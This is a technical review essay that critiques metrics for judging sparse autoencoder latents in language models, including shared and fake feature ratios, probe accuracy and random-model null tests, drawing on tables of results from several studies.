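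Two further results in the study do not provide independent support. The average *W* of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average magnitude of *W* among the rejected ones, but a large gap is unsurprising because the latents were selected by *W*. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values of *W* as a sign that a latent is misleading, but useless latents should produce some negative values by chance, and the threshold relies on this.

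Selection also does not prove that a latent is faithful. If positive reviews in the dataset tended to be longer, the method could correctly select a latent for text length. Enkhbayar accepts that the method finds statistical associations, not causes.

The 10% target is approximate because the guarantee requires twins with the correct joint distribution, and Enkhbayar draws them from a Gaussian fitted to the latents' means and correlations. Latent values are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked latents is zero on 95% of the inputs, but its Gaussian twin would almost never be exactly zero, so swapping the two would change the joint distribution. The study also covers only one SAE, one task and one random draw of the twins, and another draw could select different latents.

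### The shared feature ratio

The shared feature ratio (SFR) requires neither labels nor an interpretation of any latent. A researcher trains two SAEs on the same activations from different random seeds and counts the latents in the first that have a close match in the second:

$$\text{SFR} = \frac{\text{number of latents } i \text{ with } \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7}{D}$$

Here $d_i$ is a latent's direction in the first SAE and $d'_j$ is a direction in the second. The null hypothesis is that a latent's direction depends only on the seed, so that matches occur by chance. Chance matches are almost impossible at this threshold. For an SAE with 12,288 latents trained on GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the closest of that many random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14. Matching directions need not be identical, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of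 about 46 degrees.

Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version. They pair the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which maximizes total similarity, and do this separately for the encoder patterns and the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The choice between one-to-one pairing and nearest matches seems to matter little in practice, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that both methods matched nearly the same latents.

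The SAE's settings matter much more. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared for an SAE on Pythia-160M with about 33,000 latents, compared with 30% for their larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even when they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the others. The shared fraction fell with a larger dictionary or more active latents, and rose with longer training.

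*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline with size:

| Latents in each SAE | Matched latents | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest SAEs also had twice as many active latents per token, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop. They still had the lowest SFR and by far the most reproducible latents, so selecting for the highest SFR would favor the dictionary with 470 matches over the one with 17,856.

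SAEs with a high SFR can also have worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAE designs on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents, and called a latent unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other seeds. With about 60 active latents per token, 9.8% of latents were unstable in TopK SAEs but only 0.3% in SAEs with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. However, the TopK SAEs explained 89% of the variance, compared with 83% for the ReLU SAEs.

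Estimates from few seeds are also uncertain. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trains five small SAEs with 64 latents each and estimates how reproducibility differs between topics. The interval that reflects the choice of seeds is nearly three times as wide as the one that reflects only the choice of documents. Five seeds give ten pairs of SAEs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent.

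### Reproducibility with more training data

A low SFR could mean that the SAEs have not seen enough data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
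|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction and one-latent probe scores were already close to those of the reference, in some cases with only 5 million tokens. An SAE can therefore do well on both while sharing few latents with a better-trained one.

The BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens was somewhat related to the reference, since the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of its latents. But the directions were usually too far apart to count as a match, and partners this far apart can have quite different meanings. In one ReLU example with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the smaller run responded to medical words, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

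These figures don't isolate the effect of the seed, because the SAEs differ in their training data. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Different starting weights might have lowered the figures further. The highest achievable score is also unlikely to be 100%, since two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens from different seeds would probably disagree too. More data does not seem to remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

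### Comparing the effects of matched latents

Even a perfect match between directions does not mean that two latents do the same thing, because they may fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares their effects instead. He removes one latent's contribution from the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the output, δ. He then does the same with the matching latent from another seed to get δ′. The pair passes if

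$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over a set of test images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass. The networks are DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

Li tested 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings:

| Setting | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Ablations have nearly the same effect |
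|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 79% | 70% |

Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but 11% to 41% of the pairs with such cosines failed, so the SFR overstates how many latents are interchangeable in these networks. The null hypothesis is that the second latent is not a learned counterpart of the first. None of the 9,600 pairs with latents from SAEs with random decoder directions passed, and neither did any of the 4,608 pairs whose partners Li had shuffled.

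Another of his checks shows that comparing decoder directions alone can match latents that have different effects. He copied each SAE and reassigned the encoder patterns to different latents while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of 1, so an SFR based on those directions would be 100%, even though none of the 640 pairs he tested had matching effects.

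### False latents and alternative decompositions

An unshared latent might be an artefact of one training run, or it might belong to one of several equally good ways to describe the same activations. Suppose an activation often contains the vector (1, 0, 0). One SAE might rebuild it from two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each firing at about 0.83. Another might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), also firing at about 0.83. Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents, but the cosine between any latent in the first SAE and any in the second is 0.36, which is too low for any of them to count as shared.

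*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that this happens in real SAEs. In the middle layers of the ten models it tests, a single direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations, and SAEs trained from different seeds use different latents to reconstruct it. The study measures a latent's importance by how much the model's prediction loss rises when the latent is set to zero. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

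These latents seem important partly because they cancel each other's errors. In the example, removing one latent from the first SAE leaves the other's sideways component of 0.67 uncancelled. An L1 penalty discourages such pairs because their firing values add up to 1.67, while a single latent along (1, 0, 0) would fire at only 1. When the researchers added a penalty of this kind to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. These latents were therefore unshared because TopK training did not favor one decomposition over another.

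This explains the instability of the most important latents but not most of the instability in the dictionary. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, the SFR for the whole dictionary was still between 44% and 68%. The recurring subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found behind unstable latents may explain more of the instability. They tested the idea on synthetic activations with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features recurred in nearly every SAE and matched the true features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly.

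In this synthetic case, the true directions exist but the SAE finds only the plane that contains them, so the unshared latents are not equally valid alternatives. In the example with (1, 0, 0), by contrast, nothing about the activations favours either pair of latents. A low SFR can occur in both cases. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. If SAEs keep disagreeing as the data grows, at least one of these assumptions is probably wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement.

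The idea of alternative decompositions also has limits in practice. If a second SAE contained the same information as an unshared latent, only divided differently, a combination of its latents should replace that latent. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to each latent in the first. For pairs without a close match, the weighted sum reproduced the effect of the ablation in at most 11 cases per setting, out of 544 to 2,048. Two SAEs may cover the same subspace but divide the inputs so differently that neither can replace the other's individual latents.

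Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to break down activations, not a definitive list of the model's features. That seems right for the unshared latents. A latent's failure to recur is a reason to doubt that it is a basic unit of the model, but not enough to call it spurious.

### One latent under four tests

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on the word "therefore" and nothing else. The word is common in worked solutions, so the latent is among the 100 candidates for reasoning, and every other seed produces a latent with the same direction. The results would be:

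| Measure | Latents in the denominator | Null hypothesis | Result for the "therefore" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token injection | 100 candidates for reasoning | Inserting its top tokens has no effect | Token-driven |
| Knockoffs for film sentiment | 512 most active latents | No association with sentiment, given the other latents | Not selected, if it is active enough to be tested |
| SFR | The whole dictionary | Its direction depends only on the seed | Shared |
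| FFR | The whole dictionary | None | Not fake |

Token injection and knockoffs would flag this latent as suspect, because it represents a word rather than reasoning and doesn't help in judging film reviews. The SFR and FFR would not flag it, because it recurs across seeds and almost never fires on random tokens. These results don't contradict each other, since the methods test different properties. Knockoffs might well select the latent if the labels recorded whether a text is a mathematical proof.

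For the same reason, ranking the published percentages doesn't show which SAE has the most spurious latents. The 90% from token injection refers to 90 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 (0.5%), and the 75% from knockoffs refers to 383 latents in a dictionary of 32,768 (1.2%). Neither the 90% nor the 75% is an estimate for the whole dictionary, because the researchers tested only latents they had picked for standing out on reasoning texts or for being unusually active.

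## The two measures compared across language models

Even a single measure can mislead when the SAEs being compared come from different language models. Cho and colleagues calculated probe accuracy and the FFR for SAEs on several language models, so their study is a good test of how far each measure carries over from one model to another.

### Training text and settings

Cho and colleagues sampled roughly 100 to 180 million tokens of text generated by each language model. They compared this text with two standard sources of training text, the Pile (a public collection that includes web pages, books and code) and FineWeb (filtered web pages). They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, or 150 million for LLaMA 3.1 8B, and repeated each run with a second random seed.

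| Language model | Layer | Latents (*D*) | Active per token (*k*) | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 8 of 12 | 12,288 | 48 | 0.0002 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18 of 24 | 14,336 | 48 | 0.0002 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 24 of 32 | 15,360 | 64 | 0.0001 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 of 26 | 18,432 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 12 of 16 | 14,336 | 48 | 0.0002 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 21 of 28 | 18,432 | 64 | 0.0001 |
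| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 16,384 | 80 | 0.00006 |

For any one language model, the SAEs differ only in training text and seed, so the effect of the training text is fairly easy to isolate. Differences between language models are harder to interpret because the dictionary size, the number of active latents and the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the SAE's weights) also change. The published settings also list no Pile or FineWeb SAEs for either Pythia model, although the results include scores for them.

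### Twelve wins out of 18

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of probes on the reconstruction. Each cell lists the accuracies for SAEs trained on self-generated text, the Pile and FineWeb, in that order.

| Language model | SST-2 | CoLA | Yelp Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 77.5 / 75.0 / 77.2 | 70.8 / 69.1 / 69.9 | 65.3 / 64.4 / 65.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 84.5 / 83.1 / 83.5 | 72.8 / 72.6 / 72.5 | 93.4 / 92.9 / 94.0 |
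| Pythia 2.8B | 80.5 / 83.7 / 82.6 | 69.9 / 67.8 / 63.7 | 93.9 / 94.4 / 94.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.3 / 80.9 / 83.9 | 74.8 / 74.3 / 72.9 | 95.4 / 94.4 / 95.0 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 83.4 / 84.3 / 84.9 | 74.7 / 74.1 / 74.1 | 94.3 / 94.3 / 94.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 85.3 / 85.0 / 84.2 | 68.9 / 68.9 / 68.3 | 95.5 / 95.3 / 95.4 |

The SAEs trained on self-generated text score highest in 12 of the 18 cells, and Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that these SAEs reflect the model's activations more accurately. But the averages over all 18 cells are almost identical: 81.0% for self-generated text, 80.9% for FineWeb and 80.8% for the Pile.

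The averages are close because most of the wins are small and a few of the losses are large. In 11 of the 12 wins, the margin over the better of the two alternatives is less than one percentage point, and on CoLA with LLaMA 3.2 3B it is 0.01 points. The worst loss is on SST-2 with Gemma, where self-generated text scores 6.65 points below FineWeb. Gemma's generated text had unusually little variety at the start, with first tokens covering only 0.4% of the vocabulary, compared with 21.5% for GPT-2. That may have hurt the SAEs, but the same SAEs have the best scores for Gemma on CoLA and Yelp.

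The narrow lead over FineWeb also depends on one result, CoLA with Pythia 2.8B, where the FineWeb SAEs score 6.1 points below those trained on self-generated text. Without that result, the FineWeb SAEs would have the higher average.

Counting 18 cells also overstates the evidence, because the three tasks reuse the same SAEs. If we average over the tasks, self-generated text comes first for three of the six language models and last for two. Cho and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between seeds, and many of the gaps are no larger than the reseeding noise that Yin and colleagues described. The results therefore give little reason to prefer any of the three training texts.

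### Guessing on CoLA

Cho and colleagues emphasise CoLA, where self-generated text ranks first for all six language models. CoLA is also the task where the probes do little better than guessing.

In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) collected CoLA's 10,657 sentences from linguistics books and articles. They labelled 70.5% of them acceptable, using the original authors' judgements wherever possible, so a classifier that calls every sentence acceptable is right 70.5% of the time. The SAE scores range from 63.7% to 74.8%, and eight of the 18 are below this baseline. Cho and colleagues do not say which part of CoLA they tested on, but this makes little difference because the acceptable share is 71.3% in one of the two main parts and 69.2% in the other.

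A realistic maximum score is also below 100%. Five linguistics PhD students judged 200 of the sentences and agreed with the labels 86.1% of the time on average. The best SAE score is little more than a quarter of the way from chance to this human level.

A score below the majority-class rate doesn't prove that the reconstruction lacks information about grammar. All the scores for Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 3.2 3B are below 70.5%, and these two models have the widest activations of the six, with 2,560 and 3,072 numbers. CoLA has only 8,551 training sentences, so a probe with that many weights could easily learn chance patterns. But the SAEs for these two models also had the lowest learning rate of the six, and they may be worse. A probe on the original activations would help separate the two explanations, because it has the same number of weights but doesn't depend on the SAE.

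Adding F1 scores, which Cho and colleagues planned to measure, would not have solved the problem. If "acceptable" is the positive class, a classifier that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.83. Warstadt and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient instead:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the probe classifies correctly, *FP* is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts, and *FN* is the number of acceptable ones it rejects. The coefficient is about 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels, whatever the class balance, and 1 for perfect predictions. Suppose 705 of 1,000 sentences are acceptable, and a probe rejects 60 of the 295 unacceptable sentences and 45 of the 705 acceptable ones. Its accuracy is 72%, which looks respectable next to the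 scores above, but its MCC is only 0.21, compared with an average of 0.70 for the PhD students.

### The missing baseline

The published scores leave out AG News and the baseline probes on the original activations. The missing baseline matters a great deal when comparing SAEs across language models, but less within one model, because all three SAEs would share it.

GPT-2's scores on Yelp Polarity are between 64% and 65%, while every other model scores at least 92%. GPT-2 might represent sentiment poorly, or its SAEs might lose the information. Review length could also matter, since the GPT-2 SAEs were trained on sequences of 128 tokens and the others on at least 512. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much smaller gap on a similar task, classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews, where probes on 20 latents reach 80% for GPT-2 and 87% for Pythia 1.4B. This makes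 it less likely that GPT-2 itself represents sentiment poorly, but only its baseline on Yelp could confirm that.

### Fake features as counts

Cho and colleagues report FFRs as percentages, so GPT-2's value of 0.1139 means 0.1139% of latents, or 14. Reading it as a fraction would give about 1,400 latents, far above the TopK limit. The next table gives every FFR as a number of latents and as a share of the TopK limit, which is 10*k* latents. Most of the counts are whole or half numbers, as expected for averages of two SAEs.

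| Language model | Self-generated | Pile | FineWeb | Share of the TopK limit, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 2.9% / 3.0% / 4.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 55.5 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 11.6% / 11.6% / 11.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 71.5 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 11.2% / 10.7% / 10.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100.0 | 104.5 | 110.5 | 15.6% / 16.3% / 17.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.9% / 1.3% / 1.8% |
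| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 5.5% / 8.4% / 7.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 68.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 8.5% / 10.9% / 11.3% |

Cho and colleagues report that self-generated text gives the lowest FFR in five of seven models. Its margin over the Pile is half a latent for GPT-2, or one latent in one of the two SAEs, about two latents for LLaMA 3.2 1B, and 4.5 for Gemma. But on Pythia 2.8B, self-generated text does worse by 4.5 latents.

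Only the two larger LLaMA models show a clear difference. Their SAEs have 15 (30%) and 19.5 (22%) fewer latents above the threshold than the better alternative. This is a substantial reduction in latents that fire often on random tokens, but it affects only about 0.1% of the dictionary. Whether it is an improvement depends on what those latents represent.

Cho and colleagues attribute the Pythia exceptions to Pythia having been trained on the Pile, so that neither the Pile nor the similar FineWeb text is out of distribution for it. This could explain why self-generated text has no advantage there. But if in-distribution text kept the FFR low, the Pile should give an FFR at least as low as FineWeb does on Pythia, and FineWeb gives the lower FFR for both Pythia models.

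### Model size and the TopK limit

The study also concludes that larger models within a family have more fake features and are therefore harder to interpret. For the SAEs trained on self-generated text, the FFR rises with model size, from 0.39% to 0.47% across the two Pythia models and from 0.03% to 0.19% to 0.42% across the three LLaMA models.

The increase for Pythia could easily come from the SAE settings. The SAE for the larger model has 64 active latents per token instead of 48, and this extra activity can push more latents over the threshold. As a share of the TopK limit, the result falls slightly, from 11.6% to 11.2%, and it also falls for the SAEs trained on the Pile and FineWeb. But dividing by the limit may not be the right correction. If frequent latents reflect a fixed set of directions in the language model, their number need not grow with *k*, and the increase from 55.5 to 71.5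 could be real.

The LLaMA trend remains after the correction, with the share of the limit rising from 0.9% to 5.5% to 8.5%. But size is not the only difference. As model size increases, the learning rate falls and *k* rises from 48 to 64 to 80. The 8B model also comes from an earlier release, and its SAE training used 50% more data. To attribute the trend to size, researchers would need SAEs with the same settings on all three models, or several values of *k* for each.

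Pythia 1.4B and LLaMA 3.2 1B are similar in size and make a better-matched pair. Their SAEs have the same dictionary size, *k*, learning rate, sequence length and relative depth, and both models have activations of 2,048 numbers. Yet with self-generated text, 55.5 latents exceed the threshold for Pythia and only 4.5 for LLaMA. The average probe accuracies for the same SAEs are 83.6% and 84.1%. Some property of the language model other than its size must have a large effect on the FFR that doesn't show up in the probe accuracies.

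The random text is one possible cause. LLaMA 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Pythia about 50,000 and Gemma 256,000, so drawing tokens at random produces different input for each model. The FFR therefore lacks a common test set, whereas the same film reviews can be used as input for different models.

### Agreement between seeds

Because Cho and colleagues trained every SAE with two seeds, they could also calculate the shared feature ratio (SFR). They report it for five models:

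| Language model | Self-generated | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

In the five models where self-generated text gives the lowest FFR, it never gives the highest SFR, and it gives the lowest in four of them. The two measures therefore favour different SAEs in all five. The SFR also disagrees with the count of probe wins. The differences in SFR involve many more latents than the differences in FFR. For LLaMA 3.2 3B, self-generated text produces 15 fewer latents above the FFR threshold than FineWeb, but about 760 fewer that recur with the second seed.

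Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models know, while the text the models generate is too narrow. They regard the higher probe scores as evidence that SAEs trained on self-generated text are nevertheless more faithful, but the average scores are too close to support that. Their reconstruction tests don't show a clear advantage for self-generated text either. FineWeb SAEs damaged the language model's predictions more when their reconstructions replaced its activations, but Pile SAEs did about as well as the ones trained on self-generated text.

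The results support the original hypothesis better when self-generated text is compared with instruction datasets, which are collections of questions and commands with model answers. Pythia never had instruction training, so this text should be unfamiliar to it. For Pythia 2.8B, the SFR was 29.1% with self-generated text, about 22% with two instruction datasets (Alpaca and Open-Instruct) and 12.8% with a third (FLAN). For Pythia 1.4B, FLAN again gave a lower SFR than self-generated text (61.1% compared with 71.5%), but the other two were within about 0.1 percentage points of self-generated text.

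Cho and colleagues also swapped the generated text between the two Pythia models. The SFR was lower with a model's own text than with the other model's, at 22.9% versus 29.1% for the larger model and 68.9% versus 71.5% for the smaller one. Both models learned from the same data, so this is some evidence that a model's own text helps. However, each SFR comes from a single pair of SAEs, and instruction datasets may be more repetitive as well as less familiar to the models.

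The SFR is no easier to compare across language models than the FFR. In the FaithfulSAE experiments, it was above 50% for GPT-2 and about 10% for LLaMA 3.1 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on both models with the same learning rate and 64 active latents per token, and reported the opposite order, 47% for GPT-2 and 66% for LLaMA. The two studies used different layers and training text, and the second counted only latents that fire regularly, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the low learning rate in the FaithfulSAE experiments probably contributed to LLaMA's low SFR there. Cho and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 or less for three models, which all had an SFR below 30%, while the other four had an SFR of 38% or higher.

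### Very large activations

Language models are not fully comparable even with identical SAE settings, because their activations can be distributed very differently. In many models, a few activation values are extremely large at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, which help turn the tokens into attention sinks that later layers attend to by default. The large values also create the dominant direction that SAEs trained with different seeds reconstruct with different latents.

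This direction makes explained variance misleading as well. If it accounts for a share *w* of the variance, the unexplained share *u* splits into two parts:

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is about (1 − *w*) times the error on everything else. In GPT-2, *w* is 0.97, so an SAE can miss 14% of the remaining variance and still seem to explain more than 99.5%. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured this for SAEs with 64 active latents at the middle layer of each model:

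| Language model | Variance along the dominant direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |

The Gemma SAE looks more than 100 times worse than the Qwen SAE on total variance, but it is clearly better on the other directions, which presumably carry most of what the text is about.

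Probe scores are affected much less. Removing the dominant direction from the original activations changed the accuracy of ordinary probes by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models tested, averaged over four tasks. Probes on the dominant direction alone reached only 38% to 40% accuracy, compared with 79% or more for the full activation. The direction is very large but carries little information about the labels, and refitting a probe can remove its effect.

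The researchers also trained SAEs without the dominant direction and then added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the damage to predictions by 44% for Qwen and by 11% or less for the other models. The average accuracy of probes on 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point for every model, although accuracy on single tasks changed by up to 3.1 points. These probes averaged the latents over all tokens. When the probes used only the last token, the change was larger in one case, with accuracy rising from 55.9% to 61.8% for Pythia 160M.

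The FFR may be more vulnerable. For ordinary tokens in Qwen, about 27 of the 64 active latents point at least slightly along the dominant direction, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia 1.4B. Only about 100 latents in the Qwen SAE point that way, so each fires on roughly a quarter of ordinary tokens on average. Many of them must exceed a 10% threshold on ordinary text, and they may well exceed it on random tokens too. This is an inference, because the study did not calculate FFRs, but if it is right, a model's activations could raise the ratio without any change in the SAE's design.

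Applying the same filter to every model doesn't make them comparable either. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in LLaMA 3.1 8B, but the share is still 92% in Pythia 1.4B and hardly changes in Qwen. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia 1.4B, it is over 90% at the middle layer but 11% at the last one. Cho and colleagues used SAEs about three quarters of the way through each model, so the middle-layer figures may not apply to them.

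### Requirements for a fair comparison

Each language model needs its own probe baseline. The massive-activations study provides one, along with SAEs that share the same *k*, the same relative depth and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. The table gives average accuracies over four tasks (SST-2, AG News, Amazon reviews and the emotions in short texts):

| Language model | Ordinary probe | 20 latents, all tokens averaged | Gap | 20 latents, last token |
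|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 80.0% | 75.1% | 4.9 | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 79.2% | 73.7% | 5.5 | 55.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.9% | 78.8% | 5.1 | 65.1% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86.0% | 79.0% | 7.0 | 66.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 7.0 | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.0% | 80.5% | 5.5 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.4% | 79.8% | 6.6 | 69.1% |

The GPT-2 SAEs rank seventh out of eight by probe accuracy, but first by how little accuracy they lose relative to the ordinary probe. This loss is the better measure of SAE quality because it removes most of the advantage of a more capable language model. It is still imperfect because an ordinary probe can use 4,096 numbers on LLaMA but only 768 on GPT-2, while the SAE probes use 20 latents on both.

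Comparing models also requires using the same pooling method. Switching from the average over all tokens to the last token lowers accuracy by 8 to 18 points, more than the largest difference between any two models in the averaged column. It also moves LLaMA 3.1 8B ahead of Gemma 2 9B. Researchers should report the majority-class rate for each task next to the accuracy, or use a score such as MCC or AUROC for tasks as unbalanced as CoLA.

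L0 and dictionary size are harder to match. They need attention because *SAEBench* found that absorption got worse with scale in every SAE design in its early tests. It did not get worse in a later design called Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. If two models have activations of different widths, a researcher can give their SAEs the same number of latents or the same ratio of latents to width, but not both. The practical solution is to train SAEs with several sizes and L0 values for each model and compare the resulting curves. If the ranking changes along the curves, no single ranking of the models is correct.

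Matching relative depth is a reasonable start, but it does not guarantee similar activations, so results from a few layers per model would be more convincing than results from one. For the FFR, researchers should also report *k*, how they drew the random tokens, and how many latents exceeded the threshold on random and ordinary text. The counts on ordinary text would help explain the twelvefold difference between Pythia 1.4B and LLaMA 3.2 1B.

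## What the scores look like on random controls

A baseline probe on the original activations shows how much accuracy an SAE loses, but not how much of the remaining accuracy comes from what the SAE learned. To find out, a researcher can prevent the learning and calculate the score again. A score that measures learned features should then fall to about chance level. If it stays high, most of it must come from something else. Researchers call this a null test, and they can run it by randomizing either the language model or part of the SAE.

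### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 64 latents for every number in the activation and 32 active latents per token, and they trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers compared five versions of each language model:

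| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | The same, but kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output |
| Step 0 | Used the model's original starting weights, from before any training |
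| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every occurrence of a token a new random input vector |

The noise control breaks the link between the text and the activations, so no description of the text should predict when a latent fires.

To score interpretability, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from texts that activated it. They then gave the same model texts with certain tokens marked and had it use the description to judge whether the latent had fired on those tokens. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The randomized versions' explained variance and cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions were also closer to the trained model's values than to the noise control's. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens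 gave similar results.

The trained and random models did differ in some ways. Interpretability scores were relatively low for random versions of the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that these scores could tell trained and random one-layer models apart. Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's firing spreads over the vocabulary. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was mostly lower and did not rise, so their latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth.

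These latents are not necessarily spurious, because a random network still gives each token its own vector, and a latent that fires on "lion" may describe that network correctly. Heap and colleagues show why an SAE could find such latents when an input is *x* = *Az* plus a little noise, where *z* is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of *A* are directions. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces *WAz* plus noise, which has the same sparse strengths along new directions. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network even made it easier to encode sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure in the text or create it, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

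The test therefore shows that a high interpretability score is not evidence of learned computation. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly explained by how the descriptions were generated and scored.

None of these scores come from probes. Probes for a text's topic or language would probably still work on a random model, because averaging the activations of single-token latents gives something close to a word count, which is often enough to identify a topic. Similarly, Alain and Bengio found that random layers made digits easier to classify. Labels that depend on more than surface tokens should be a stricter test. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained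 networks than from random ones.

### Random SAEs on real language models

Korznikov and colleagues leave the language model intact and stop part of the SAE from learning. They use three controls:

| Control | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Each latent's direction | When each latent fires |
| Frozen encoder | The pattern each latent compares with the activation | Each latent's firing threshold and direction |
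| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction stays within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start | When each latent fires, and its direction within that limit |

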